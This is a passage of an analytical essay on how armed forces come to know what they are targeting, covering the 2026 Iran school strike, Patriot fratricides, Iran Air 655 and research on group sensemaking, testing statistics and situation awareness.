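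In a report quoted by the Los Angeles Times, a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found that the United States had breached its duty to do everything feasible to check whether the school was a military target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike amounted to the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission's report is not binding. It attributes the failure to verify to the United States, not to a particular officer. A state can plainly check its own analysts' remarks or a commercial satellite image, even if one officer with a list and a deadline might not have been able to. Human Rights Watch (2026) had noted in March that US forces had in recent years relied on several intelligence sources and confirmed that a target was lawful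 before approving a strike. It argued that this practice had broken down if old information had led to the attack.

The Pentagon had still not released its own report in September. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described plans to withhold it until after the US elections at the earliest, while Congress considered legislation to force its release. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news report drawing on The Atlantic, still listed the causes of the strike as undisclosed. The official findings may therefore correct important details, including what the 2019 remark contained and which warnings commanders saw.

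### What the US military knew

Philosophers' accounts of group knowledge differ on whether the US military knew that the building was a school. On a summative view that requires only one member to know, the military knew in 2019 if the analyst recognized a school and not merely a new wall. Whether it still knew in 2026 depends on whether the analyst, or the colleague who heard about it, was still in the service and remembered. If a group knows something only when a large share of its members do, the military never knew that the building was a school.

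Distributed knowledge in the logicians' sense is easier to establish. Halpern and Moses defined it for networks of computers, so the tool that stored the remark can count as a member of the group even if the analyst retired years ago. If the remark identified the building as a school, then by this definition the military had distributed knowledge of that fact on the day of the attack, though this did not protect anyone in the building.

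On Gilbert's account, a group believes what its members have committed themselves to accepting as a body. The best candidate here is the entry in the official database, which several layers of specialists had approved. On this view, the military believed that the site was a Revolutionary Guard facility, and since this was false, it did not know what the building was.

Under Bird's theory, the verdict depends on whether the written remark was more like a published paper or a clue in a buried police file. People with access to the tool could presumably have read the remark, but planners worked from a database that was not connected to the tool. The remark therefore could not affect what the military did, and it fails Bird's considered test. Hiller and Randall would reach the same verdict, because they require something that actually combines the separate reports. Maven was enough like the central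 computer in their police example for staff to rely on it, but it did not combine the old classification with the evidence against that classification.

Lackey considers the beliefs of a group's operative members, here the commanders and their targeting staff. They apparently believed the site was military, so on her account the military did not know that it was a school. The military's belief that the site was military was also unjustified, because she counts evidence that members should have had, including the analyst's remark and up-to-date images. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders already had warnings that made their belief unjustified even without that evidence.

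There is much less disagreement about whether the military knew that its records needed checking. According to CNN, individual commanders had been warned, and the targeting platform showed the alerts to the people who approved the strikes, as Bird's test requires. Lackey's account leaves some room for doubt, because an officer who sees the same alert on hundreds of records may dismiss it as routine and never come to believe that a particular record is unreliable. An officer who did believe the alert knew that she did not know what was in the building, and therefore that she did not meet the knowledge condition for attacking it.

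## From engineers and testers to operators

While analysts study a particular place, such as a depot or a naval compound, engineers and testers study a weapon that other people will use later, in places the engineers and testers have never seen. Much of what they learn is therefore conditional, for example that the software makes more mistakes if there is dust at the target. This knowledge helps only if it reaches someone who can see whether there is dust.

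### What engineers and testers find out

Engineers know what they assumed when they designed the weapon. If its software learned from examples, they can also find out which ones. Some of this knowledge may lie outside the armed forces, because AI weapons use models that companies developed for civilian purposes, as *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out. Testers know how often the weapon failed in each condition they tried and which conditions they did not try.

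A single overall error rate hides much of this. At the depot, 2% of the software's identifications are false in clear air and 15% in dust. If nine in ten of the identifications in the test come from clear air, the overall rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 15% = 3.3%

An official who sees only this figure will conclude that the software meets the commander's 5% limit. The figure is correct for the test as a whole, but it averages the results from clear air and dust, so it doesn't show whether the software meets the limit in each condition.

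Testers also cannot test every condition. To be 95% confident that the error rate in one condition is below 5%, they need 59 trials in that condition without an error, because software with a 5% error rate would pass all 59 only about 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). Dust, darkness, smoke and rain can each be present or absent, which makes 16 combinations and requires 944 error-free trials. A fifth factor, such as camouflage, would double that number. Testers have to pick the combinations that seem most important, and an operator who meets a different one has no measured error rate for it, though she may not realize this.

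### What gets lost on the way

The tester's 15% figure can reach the operator by several routes, but each loses some information. Officials write the specification, which states what the weapon must be able to do, before anyone has tested the weapon, so it can't include the tester's figure. If the specification requires an overall error rate below 5% without mentioning dust, the depot software satisfies it.

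Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working on the US Army's air defence systems. He describes weapons development as an "irreversible waterfall", in which information flows only one way, from the specification to testing and field use. Most serious evaluation happens shortly before a formal deadline, when there is rarely time or money to redesign anything. When testers find a fault at that stage, users often have to be warned about it because the engineers won't get the chance to fix it.

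The test report lists the 15% error rate among many other results, and its main readers are the officials who decide whether to accept the weapon. They may turn the result into an operating limit, such as "do not use in heavy dust". This is short enough to remember, but it leaves out the error rate and the reason for the limit. The operator has to guess how much dust is heavy, and a commander tempted to ignore the limit can't tell how much risk she would be taking.

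Limits also matter legally. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), the retired Royal Air Force lawyer William Boothby argues that commanders may assume the weapons their state gives them are lawful, within any limits stated in the legal review or the document describing the intended use. If that document does not mention dust, the depot commander has no legal prompt to ask about it.

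During the 1991 Gulf War, the clock in the Patriot, the US Army's main air defence system, was slightly inaccurate, so after many hours of continuous running the radar looked for incoming missiles in the wrong place. According to the General Accounting Office's 1992 report, which Ding (2024) cites, the Patriot project office warned users on 21 February about "very long run times" but didn't say how long that was, because officials assumed that no crew would run a battery long enough for it to matter. Four days later an Iraqi missile hit a barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 Americans, one of the worst American losses of the war. The Patriot battery there had been running for more than 100 hours, and its crew could have known this but had no way to know that it was too long.

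Manuals mostly explain normal operation. Their writers have little reason to describe a fault that the engineers expect to fix in the next version, and crews don't consult manuals during an attack. Training is more effective because it turns instructions into habits, but crews also learn from what their instructors leave out, and will expect the software to be right in combat if it was right in every exercise.

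At the moment of decision, the operator has only the display to go on. Boothby wants testers to check that a system reliably alerts its operator when it is not working as designed. He adds that a system can also get a task wrong while working exactly as designed, which such an alert would miss. With the depot software, for example, the words "military vehicle" look the same on the screen on a dusty day as on a clear one, unless the engineers gave the software some way to measure dust.

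### The Patriot in 2003

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An engineer told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an early 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else flew that high, and a mistaken shot would have been a minor concern in a nuclear war. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Its automatic mode thus kept an assumption that had been reasonable for Safeguard, and the Army never fully understood the difference.

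US Patriot units fought 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nine of them against Iraqi ballistic missiles. In the other two, they shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed the Patriot crew to fire in self-defence, and they had less than ten seconds to decide.

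Commanders then kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Soon afterwards, interference produced a false track that the software classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant this only as preparation, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, and its seeker locked on to the F/A-18. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot what it implied. Keeping the launchers on standby was a sensible precaution, but it meant that everyone giving orders had to know that bringing them to ready in automatic mode could make them fire.

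Two accounts describe what people knew beforehand. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) reviewed two decades of test reports and of assessments by the Army programme that studies how well equipment suits its users. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, published a short summary of its classified report on the Patriot's performance.

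| Who knew | What they knew before the war | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who studied the Patriot during its development | The automatic mode coped badly with ambiguous aircraft tracks | The guidance of 1984 told units not to use it |
| Soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War | There had been near misses with friendly aircraft, according to anecdotal reports | The Army came home more confident in the automatic mode |
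| Hawley, in 1992 | Research on automation predicted that crews would trust it too much | Developers and trainers did not change course |
| Operational testers | The software misclassified tracks | Engineers fixed the problem only in part, and crew training left it out |
| Participants in training exercises | The radio system for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly | Nobody produced a lasting fix |

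The last two rows concern different faults. The identification system sends a coded radio signal and waits for a friendly aircraft to reply, while track classification relies on how an object appears to the radar. The Defense Science Board wrote that the identification system's failure in 2003 was no surprise, and it was puzzled that the problem had never received enough support for a robust fix. In its public summary, the Board does not say that anyone knew about the misclassified tracks. The evidence that people did know comes from Hawley, who bases this claim on a series of operational tests. He had warned the Army himself, so he has a stake in the story.

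According to Hawley, the culture of the Patriot units emphasized "trusting the system without question", and crews went on believing that it would not confuse aircraft with missiles. He leaves open whether they never heard about the problem found in testing or heard and did little about it. Developers assumed that crews would make up for the software's errors, but no test checked whether they could. The developers were counting on crews to catch mistakes that the crews did not expect, much as Centcom's staff later counted on Maven to flag old data.

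Testers noticed that crews were struggling. Assessors usually called this a training problem for someone to fix later, but usually nobody did. After 1991 the Army even reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews. Since 2003 instructors have taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But when the Army tested new Patriot software a few years after the war, conditions like those of 2003 recurred, and the request to release the software to units largely left out the crew performance problems, which testers had again recorded.

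### From a rate to a single case

Coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights during the 2003 campaign. Around 60 Patriot units were watching the sky, so the Defense Science Board estimates that they had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, and even a very rare error could lead to a shootdown. The same two shootdowns give two very different error rates:

2 ÷ 41,000 ≈ 0.005% of friendly flights

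2 ÷ 11 ≈ 18% of US Patriot engagements

The first figure is only rough, because not every flight passed near a Patriot. A test of the software might produce a figure like it, but an operator with a "missile" on the screen needs something closer to the second. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the Patriots had engaged them all, along with the same two aircraft, the second figure would have been 2 ÷ 902, or about 0.2%, with the same software. The Board therefore thought that the largely automatic procedure would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. A crew could not learn from tests of the software alone how far to trust it, because that depended partly on what else was in the air.

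Engineers who build classifiers make a similar distinction. Precision is the share of positive identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of real targets that the system finds. Raising one usually lowers the other. Measured by engagements, the Patriot's precision in 2003 was 9 out of 11, or 82%, and its recall was 100%. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, explains that engineers have to decide how to weigh precision against recall based on how serious each kind of mistake would be. Operators then work with a system that reflects this choice, often without knowing that anyone made it.

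No realistic test could have measured the Patriot's rarest errors. Showing that the system hits fewer than one friendly flight in 20,500 would take about 61,000 flights without a mistake, by the method used above for dust. Testing can still reveal what kind of error to expect. Hawley considers his profession very good at predicting the kinds of errors that will occur and very weak at predicting how many and when. An operator who knows the kind of error can look for its signs. For example, if a crew has more than ten seconds and knows its system sometimes mistakes aircraft for missiles, it can check a track's speed and height.

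The depot operator has the same difficulty with a single vehicle. The 15% figure from testing covers all identifications in dust, but this lorry might be close and clearly visible, or half hidden. If the engineer has told her that dust hides the features the software relies on, she can judge from the picture whether those features are visible. Without that explanation, the testers can only split the dusty cases into smaller groups and count again, with fewer cases in each group.

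Machine learning adds the risk of right answers for wrong reasons. Ratti describes neural networks that seem to recognize cancer in medical images but are responding to non-medical information accidentally left in them. Suppose that one drone took all the photographs of army lorries, and its camera left a pale strip along the edge. The software could learn to recognize the strip instead of the lorries. If the test photographs came from the same drone, the software would pass with almost no errors, yet its identifications over the depot could be worthless. Testing it on more photographs from that drone would not reveal the fault.

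Boothby asks whether good test results are enough to justify using a system that may reach its answers in this way. Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox* warns that AI systems that behave predictably in simulations may produce unexpected results in the field, where they face deception and changing conditions. An opponent can also change the software's answer by altering an image too slightly for people to notice.

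### When there is nobody to ask

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, calls for military AI to be both predictable and understandable. It should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. A good test record gives some assurance that a system is predictable, at least in the conditions tested, but no assurance that people can understand it.

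Operators usually do not know the reasons because they did not build the system. The depot operator does not know why dust matters, but the engineer could quickly explain it to her. With a deep neural network, the engineers may not know either. They choose its general design, but the training process determines its internal features, which may be spread across many parts of the network and may not match any concept people use. Ratti, following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, defines a process as essentially opaque to someone if that person, given their nature, cannot know everything relevant about it.

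The definition refers to a particular person, so a system can be opaque to the operator and clear to the engineer. In that case, one message from the engineer to the operator may be enough. But if everyone's combined knowledge cannot rule out that the software relies on the wrong feature, better reporting will not help, and the organization needs new research. Wood (2024) describes a growing body of work on explaining such systems to the people who deal with them, and Boothby expects the systems to become less opaque over time.

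People can easily confuse what nobody understands about a system with what they have not been told or have not read. Calling the software a black box may be accurate, but it can also be an excuse for not having read a test report. Testers had observed the Patriot's tendency to misclassify tracks years before the war. Even when nobody understands how a network works, testers can measure how dust affects its error rate and tell the operator.

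Ratti argues that people can keep a good deal of control over opaque models. He adapts Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of human control to science. In his version, a model should respond to the standards of the discipline, and at least one scientist should be able to trace how it works. Control is a matter of degree, and opacity reduces it for some purposes but not others. In cancer research, scientists cannot use an opaque model to explain how a tumour develops, but they can use it to sort tumours into types and compare its results with clinical and laboratory measurements.

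Target recognition is a sorting task, and testers can check the software's answers on a test range, where they know what every vehicle is. The operator has no such check for the lorry in front of her, so the test results justify her confidence in the software only if her conditions resemble the testers'.

Ratti also argues that even an opaque model reflects human judgement, because people choose the data, define the task and decide which errors matter. This is true of weapons too, but the people who made these judgements are mostly engineers. If the condition is only that at least one designer understands the system, it could be met while the crew believes the opposite of what the designers know, which is close to what happened with the Patriot in 2003.

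### Whether the software can know

If no person can explain an identification, the software itself might still know what it has found. Devitt (2021) allows for this in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. She holds that machines can represent the world, and that we can say they believe something when they act as though it were true. She combines this with reliabilism, on which a true belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can give reasons. By this standard, the depot software may know on the clear day that it has found a military vehicle.

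Devitt borrows the philosopher Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which needs only a reliable skill, and reflective knowledge, which also requires some understanding of how one came to know. A weapon can have the skill without that understanding. One of her examples of a reliable system with a narrow task is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that automatically tracks and shoots at incoming missiles, using criteria such as speed and whether the object is getting closer. Ratti reports that Humphreys speaks of "machine knowledge" that people may be unable to interpret.

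One of Devitt's own comparisons, to a thermometer, supports the opposite view. A thermometer gives reliable readings that anyone can check, but few people would say it knows the temperature. Giere, who reserved knowledge for the human members of a distributed system, would say that the person reading it does. Ratti's point about human choices also fits this view, because an instrument reflects the decisions of the people who made it.

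The choice affects the knowledge condition. If software can be a knower, and the condition requires only that something in the system know what the target is, a machine could meet it with no informed person involved. Devitt, however, wants reflective knowledge and appropriate human input for lethal targeting, and she says that people in control should have knowledge that is "safe, not lucky".

Under the knowledge condition, software is better treated as an instrument, because the condition applies to whoever controls the weapon, and the software is part of what that person is supposed to control. Someone therefore has to know that the software is reliable in the present conditions, as a navigator has to know the error of his compass. If nobody has tested it in conditions like today's, nobody knows from its output what the vehicle is, even if the display shows high confidence.

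Even if software were treated as a knower, the organization would still need test results to find out how reliable it is in dust, because reliabilism makes the software's knowledge depend on its reliability. Devitt also notes that a mistake in an autonomous weapon can recur across hundreds or thousands of units, so a commander who sends a second munition to confirm what the first one detected may get the same error from both.

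## How an operations room forms one picture of events

A commander who knows how often her software makes mistakes still has to work out what is happening now. On a warship, the crew does this in the operations room, which the US Navy calls the combat information centre. Radar operators follow each aircraft or vessel as a numbered track. Other sailors add its speed and height, read the identifying code its transponder sends, and check the track against airline schedules. They report over headsets to supervisors and the captain, who has to decide whether the track is an attacker or an airliner.

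When a navigation team plots three bearings on a chart, the team can tell that one is wrong if the lines don't meet near a single point. An operations room has no such geometric check, so the captain has to judge which reports fit together, and the first one she believes affects how she interprets the rest.

### Settling on an interpretation

Hutchins treats interpreting events as what computer scientists call constraint satisfaction. *Interpretation formation as Constraint Satisfaction* (2020), a passage from his work, describes an interpretation as a set of hypotheses, some of which go together. For example, "it is a fighter" fits well with "it is diving towards us" and badly with "it is on a scheduled route". A crew looks for a set of hypotheses consistent with one another and with the evidence. When the evidence is poor, there may be more than one such set.

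In a 1991 chapter, *The Social Organization of Distributed Cognition*, and in *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins simulated such groups on a computer. Each member is a small network whose units stand for hypotheses. Units for compatible hypotheses strengthen each other, units for incompatible ones weaken each other, and outside evidence raises or lowers the activity of some units, until the network settles on an interpretation. Even a single network shows confirmation bias, because a hypothesis slightly ahead suppresses its rivals and so weakens the effect of evidence for them. The interpretation depends on how the hypotheses are linked, what evidence reaches the network and how active each unit was at the start.

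Hutchins then connected the networks. He could vary which members communicated, about which hypotheses, when, and how strongly a message affected its recipient, which he called persuasiveness. *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence*, another passage from the book, describes restarting the same community repeatedly, each time with more persuasive members. The networks moved faster and faster towards the available interpretations, "some to one, some to the other", and then responded only a little to new evidence. Strong communication can therefore split a group into two camps that resist new evidence, as well as produce a consensus that does.

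Members who communicate less are more likely to interpret events differently, provided they differ in background, evidence or expectations, so the group as a whole considers more possibilities. Hutchins asks whether people ever communicate richly enough to lose this benefit and answers only "Perhaps". As evidence he cites an experiment by Robert Buckhout, who asked groups of witnesses to agree on a description of a suspect they had all seen. The joint descriptions were more complete than the individual ones but contained significantly more false details.

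### Four observers and a cat

Paul Smart and Nigel Shadbolt of the University of Southampton built a similar model with military coalitions in mind, and in *Dynamics of Team Sensemaking* (2012) they give enough figures to follow the failure step by step. Four simulated observers have to decide whether an unseen animal is a cat or a bird. Each has beliefs about four features (fur, meowing, feathers and tweeting) and about the two animals. Every observer starts out expecting a bird, with a strength of 0.5, and then receives weak and partly conflicting evidence:

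| Evidence | Observer A | Observer B | Observer C | Observer D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Meowing | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Feathers | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Tweeting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The evidence for a cat adds up to 1.7 and the evidence for a bird to 0.7. Smart and Shadbolt ran each version 50 times. When the observers did not communicate, A and B settled on a cat, C remained undecided and D settled on a bird. When they communicated on every fourth of the 20 processing cycles, A and B still favoured a cat but were less confident. When they communicated on every cycle, all four quickly concluded that it was a bird.

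The timing of communication had a similar effect. In a run of 30 cycles, observers who communicated only during the first five soon agreed on a bird. When they communicated only during cycles 16 to 20, the result was much the same as with no communication, because each had already settled on an interpretation. Late communication preserved the correct readings of A and B but did not correct D.

Why should frequent exchange favour the answer with less evidence? Smart and Shadbolt suspect that the observers reinforced one another's initial expectation. Simple addition, though cruder than what the networks do, shows how this could happen. An observer who counts the shared expectation once has 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 in favour of a bird, still less than the 1.7 for a cat. One who counts it again for each colleague who repeats it has

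0.7 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.7

The expectation came from how the simulation was set up, not from the animal, so repeating it adds no evidence. Five reports from one faulty database mislead a commander in the same way.

Reporting only features instead of opinions did not prevent the error. All four observers still chose the bird when they communicated on every cycle. In this model, an observer who expects a bird also becomes more likely to believe in feathers, so a report of feathers may reflect that expectation. Reporting features did make the observers less sure. The final strength of belief in a bird was between 0.43 and 0.52 for A, B and C, compared with 0.82 to 0.94 when they exchanged only their conclusions.

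These networks have six beliefs each and give every colleague equal weight, so their numbers do not apply to a real crew. Stubbornness also has advantages, because a member who gives up an unpopular reading too quickly denies the others a chance to test it. The network models in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* suggest that a moderate confirmation bias often helps a group learn, while a stronger one can harm it.

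### Who hears whom

The captain of a warship has the authority to decide what the track is, because there is no time to wait for the crew to agree. Hutchins compares two versions of this arrangement in a passage of *Cognition in the Wild* that appeared online as *Communications’ Role in Hierarchy* (2020).

In the first, the members interpret the situation separately but do not communicate with the person in authority. The group may have considered many interpretations, but its decision is that of one individual. This can happen without anyone intending it. Hutchins mentions a collision at sea in which someone in the group had understood the situation correctly, but that understanding never reached the person whose interpretation everyone had to follow.

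In the second arrangement, the authority receives messages from all the other members, who do not hear one another. Each member interprets events from its own evidence, and the authority follows the overall weight of those interpretations, changing its mind if the weight shifts. Hutchins calls it "a special kind of cognitive apparatus", because it tracks the views of the whole group.

The advantage depends on the other members not hearing one another. On a shared radio circuit, the first confident report reaches everybody, and the captain may hear five people repeat a reading that only one of them formed independently. But people who hear one another can also catch one another's mistakes, as Hutchins's navigators did. If there is time, a crew could get some of both benefits by having operators make a first identification separately and then discuss it.

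Using more words also does not guarantee that people will understand them the same way. UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 5*, a reading guide, summarizes Hutchins's view that people work out the meaning of a message together, using whatever is around them. The Patriot batteries received their director's order clearly, but they fired when the director wanted them only to prepare.

### What only one member knows

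Communication can also fail because people talk mostly about what everyone already knows. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus demonstrated this in 1985 with groups of four students who had to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and candidate B only four. In some groups every member read everything, while in others each member saw only two of A's good points but all of B's, so B looked better to most of them. The members of each of these groups still had enough information between them to discover that A was better. Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile, because the correct answer can be found only by combining the members' information.

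When everyone had read everything, 83% of the groups chose A. Of the groups with a hidden profile, only 18% did.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose that each member mentions any given fact they know with a probability of 30%, independently of the others. A fact that one person knows then has a 30% chance of coming up. For a fact that all four know, the chance is

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

*Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (2022) explains that participants in the usual experimental design do not know which of their facts are shared, and tend to assume that others know what they know. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) notes that people also prefer to mention facts that support the option they already favoured.

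A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups mentioned facts all members knew more than facts only some knew. The difference was two standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. Groups that had to pool their unshared facts to find the right answer were about eight times less likely to find it than groups whose members had all the information. Groups made better decisions when they mentioned a larger proportion of their unshared facts. Talking through computers rather than face to face made no clear difference, so adding a chat channel to an operations room would probably not help by itself.

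These figures can't be used to estimate how often operations rooms make mistakes. The experimenters arranged the facts so that the shared ones were misleading, and most of the groups were made up of strangers without assigned roles. Real crews have reporting routines, so a sailor whose job is to report altitude doesn't have to decide whether to mention it. But routines cover only what their designers expected to matter, and in the depot case, which is a hidden profile, no one's job is to report dust.

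A group does not always use the facts its members mention. Experiments suggest that almost half of all groups would fail at hidden profiles even if they exchanged every relevant fact, because members interpret new information to suit their first preference. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* reports a large pre-registered experiment in which a language model acted as facilitator for human groups. According to *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026), members shared more information as a result, but their final decisions were no better.

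Groups made up only of language models face a similar problem. In the tasks in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), the shared facts create a convincing but wrong first impression, and only the unshared facts taken together show that it is wrong. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* finds that such groups can fail to disclose evidence and, separately, fail to use evidence that has been disclosed. A model making the final decision also gave more weight to facts labelled as known to several members. Such a label is useful if several people observed something independently, but relying on it gives too little weight to a figure from a single tester.

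These groups are an unreliable guide to human behaviour because they can agree more than people would, as the title of *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) indicates. The results are more directly relevant to an armed force that has several language models discuss the same intelligence, since the models may agree only because they have dropped the unusual fact.

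### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that military aircraft also used. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its captain, Will Rogers, had about seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and the launch of two missiles.

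The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compares crew members' accounts of what they had seen and reported with the data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system.

| Question | What the ship's system recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| What code did the aircraft send? | A code used by civilian aircraft | A military code associated with F-14 fighters |
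| Was it climbing? | Yes, throughout | No, it was descending towards the ship |
| How fast was it? | An ordinary speed for an airliner | Faster, and accelerating |

Rogers believed that an F-14 was diving at his ship. Aegis had tracked the aircraft correctly, unlike the Patriot's software in 2003, but Rogers relied mainly on his crew's reports to learn what Aegis was showing, so he never had to choose between the system's data and those reports.

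The military code probably came from another aircraft, on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The sailor checking transponder codes had left his device set to the range of the airfield while the airliner flew away from it. His report of an F-14 went out over the ship's internal circuit, and soon another sailor began reporting that the aircraft was losing height. Fogarty's team concluded that this second sailor, under stress, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he already believed. They called this "scenario fulfillment". The team could read the altitudes from the system's tapes, but relied largely on the crew's recollections for what people had said and thought.

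The crew resembled the simulated observers who expected a bird. An early message created an expectation, and a later report reflected that expectation instead of the measurement it was supposed to describe. To Rogers, the reported descent must have seemed to confirm the identification, although the second report was probably a consequence of the first. Another important difference from Hutchins's more successful hierarchy was that the people who reported to the captain could hear one another.

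The hidden profile experiments explain less of what happened. Several consoles could show the aircraft's height, so it was not known only to one crew member who kept silent. Someone also warned Rogers that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and he acknowledged the warning. The closest parallel is the groups that hear the decisive fact and still keep their first preference. By the time Rogers heard the warning, it was an unconfirmed possibility, while the identification and the reported dive seemed to support each other.

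The captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was watching the same aircraft, judged that it was not a threat, but his assessment did not reach Rogers before the missiles were launched. In Hutchins's terms, the two crews had explored two interpretations without comparing them. It is hard to say whether a message from the Sides would have changed the outcome, since Rogers had very little time and would have had to trust another ship's reading over his own crew's.

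The false picture even reached Washington. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first announced that the plane was diving at more than 500 miles per hour, outside its air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing at 400 to 475 miles per hour, inside the corridor.

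Before the report came out, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* cited Pentagon sources who said that overwrought sailors had misread the radar data, but the design of the displays was also part of the explanation. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, and the smaller displays gave it as a number without indicating whether it was rising or falling. A sailor had to remember the previous number and compare the two during a battle. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, had announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators. An arrow pointing upwards would have been harder to misread, and would have given everyone who could see it grounds to challenge a mistaken reading.

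### Can an operations room be aware?

Human factors specialists, who study how people work with technology, use the term "situation awareness" to discuss questions such as whether the Vincennes knew that the airliner was climbing. According to the review *State-of-Science*, the term was hardly used before the American engineer Mica Endsley and others adopted it in the late 1980s. Endsley defines it as perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. She measures it by stopping a simulation, blanking the screens and asking the participants questions. If someone had stopped the battle and asked Rogers whether the aircraft was climbing, he would have given the wrong answer.

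In *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (2006), Stanton, Stewart and colleagues treat situation awareness as a property of the whole system, including people and devices, rather than of the individual. They define it as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system", which individuals or devices may hold. According to *Distributed Situational Awareness*, a set of research notes, this approach rejects the idea of shared awareness as "misguided" because people have different goals. A sailor tracking gunboats does need different information from one tracking aircraft. But their pictures have to be compatible, and if one person believes an aircraft is climbing while another believes it is diving, their different tasks don't make both of them right.

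To study an operations room in this way, researchers record what the crew say during an exercise and often interview them afterwards. They pick out the items of information the crew used, such as "altitude" or "range", and link those that occur together. Separate diagrams show who communicated with whom and which tasks depended on which others. Stanton has applied the method to a submarine crew returning to periscope depth.

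One common measure of such a diagram is its density, the number of links divided by the number possible. With n items, n(n − 1)/2 links are possible. In an invented example with five items and seven links, the density is

7 ÷ 10 = 0.7

The density is the same whether the crew connect "altitude" with "speed" because the aircraft is climbing or because they wrongly think it is diving. The diagrams can show that a piece of information never reached the captain. To check whether the information he did receive was true, researchers have to compare it with a record of events, as Fogarty's team did.

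Endsley objects that only people can be aware of anything. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), she argues that displays and documents hold information, which becomes awareness only when a person takes it in. On her view, Aegis contained the correct altitude, but the sailors who misread it and the captain who believed them were not aware of it. Giere likewise held that only people can know things.

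Her critics answer that her unit of analysis is too small. In *Is situation awareness all in the mind?*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues compare rival accounts of where awareness lies and conclude that the distributed account explains the most about systems of people and technology. In *Broken components versus broken systems*, Salmon, Walker and Stanton go further and argue that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. An investigator who follows their advice examines the display and the voice circuit as well as the sailor, and on the Vincennes the practical improvements were to be found in the display and the circuit.

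Stanton, Salmon and Walker, in *Let the Reader Decide*, add that a growing number of studies support their approach and that proponents of an established paradigm tend to resist change. The studies may show that the distributed approach is useful, but that would not settle whether a console is aware of anything. Salmon and Plant (2022) have since extended the idea to automated vehicles and even to whole societies, where "awareness" can mean little more than that information is available and in use somewhere.

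Endsley's restriction matters more to the knowledge condition than the choice of word does. Rogers gave the order because of what he believed about the aircraft, and the correct altitude could have changed his decision only if someone had read it properly and persuaded him.

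## Checks by people outside the chain

The captain of the USS Sides was the closest thing the Vincennes had to an outside check, and he judged that the airliner was no threat. But his judgement did not reach Rogers in time, and he could not stop the launch himself.

An organization needs outsiders because a false belief looks like knowledge to the people who hold it. Planners who wrongly think a building is a naval headquarters can be as confident as planners who are right, and their files can be just as complete. To discover the mistake before the attack, someone has to compare the belief with evidence that could contradict it.

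### What makes a check independent

A checker from another unit adds little if he uses the same information as the people he is checking. The reviewers of the Belgrade target needed a source other than their outdated databases, such as the officials who had visited the new Chinese embassy.

Incentives matter because finding a mistake is often unwelcome. A planner whose commander wants 1,000 targets by the weekend gains nothing by removing one. Someone whose job is to check targets for civilians has more reason to object, though perhaps not if the same commander decides whether they get promoted.

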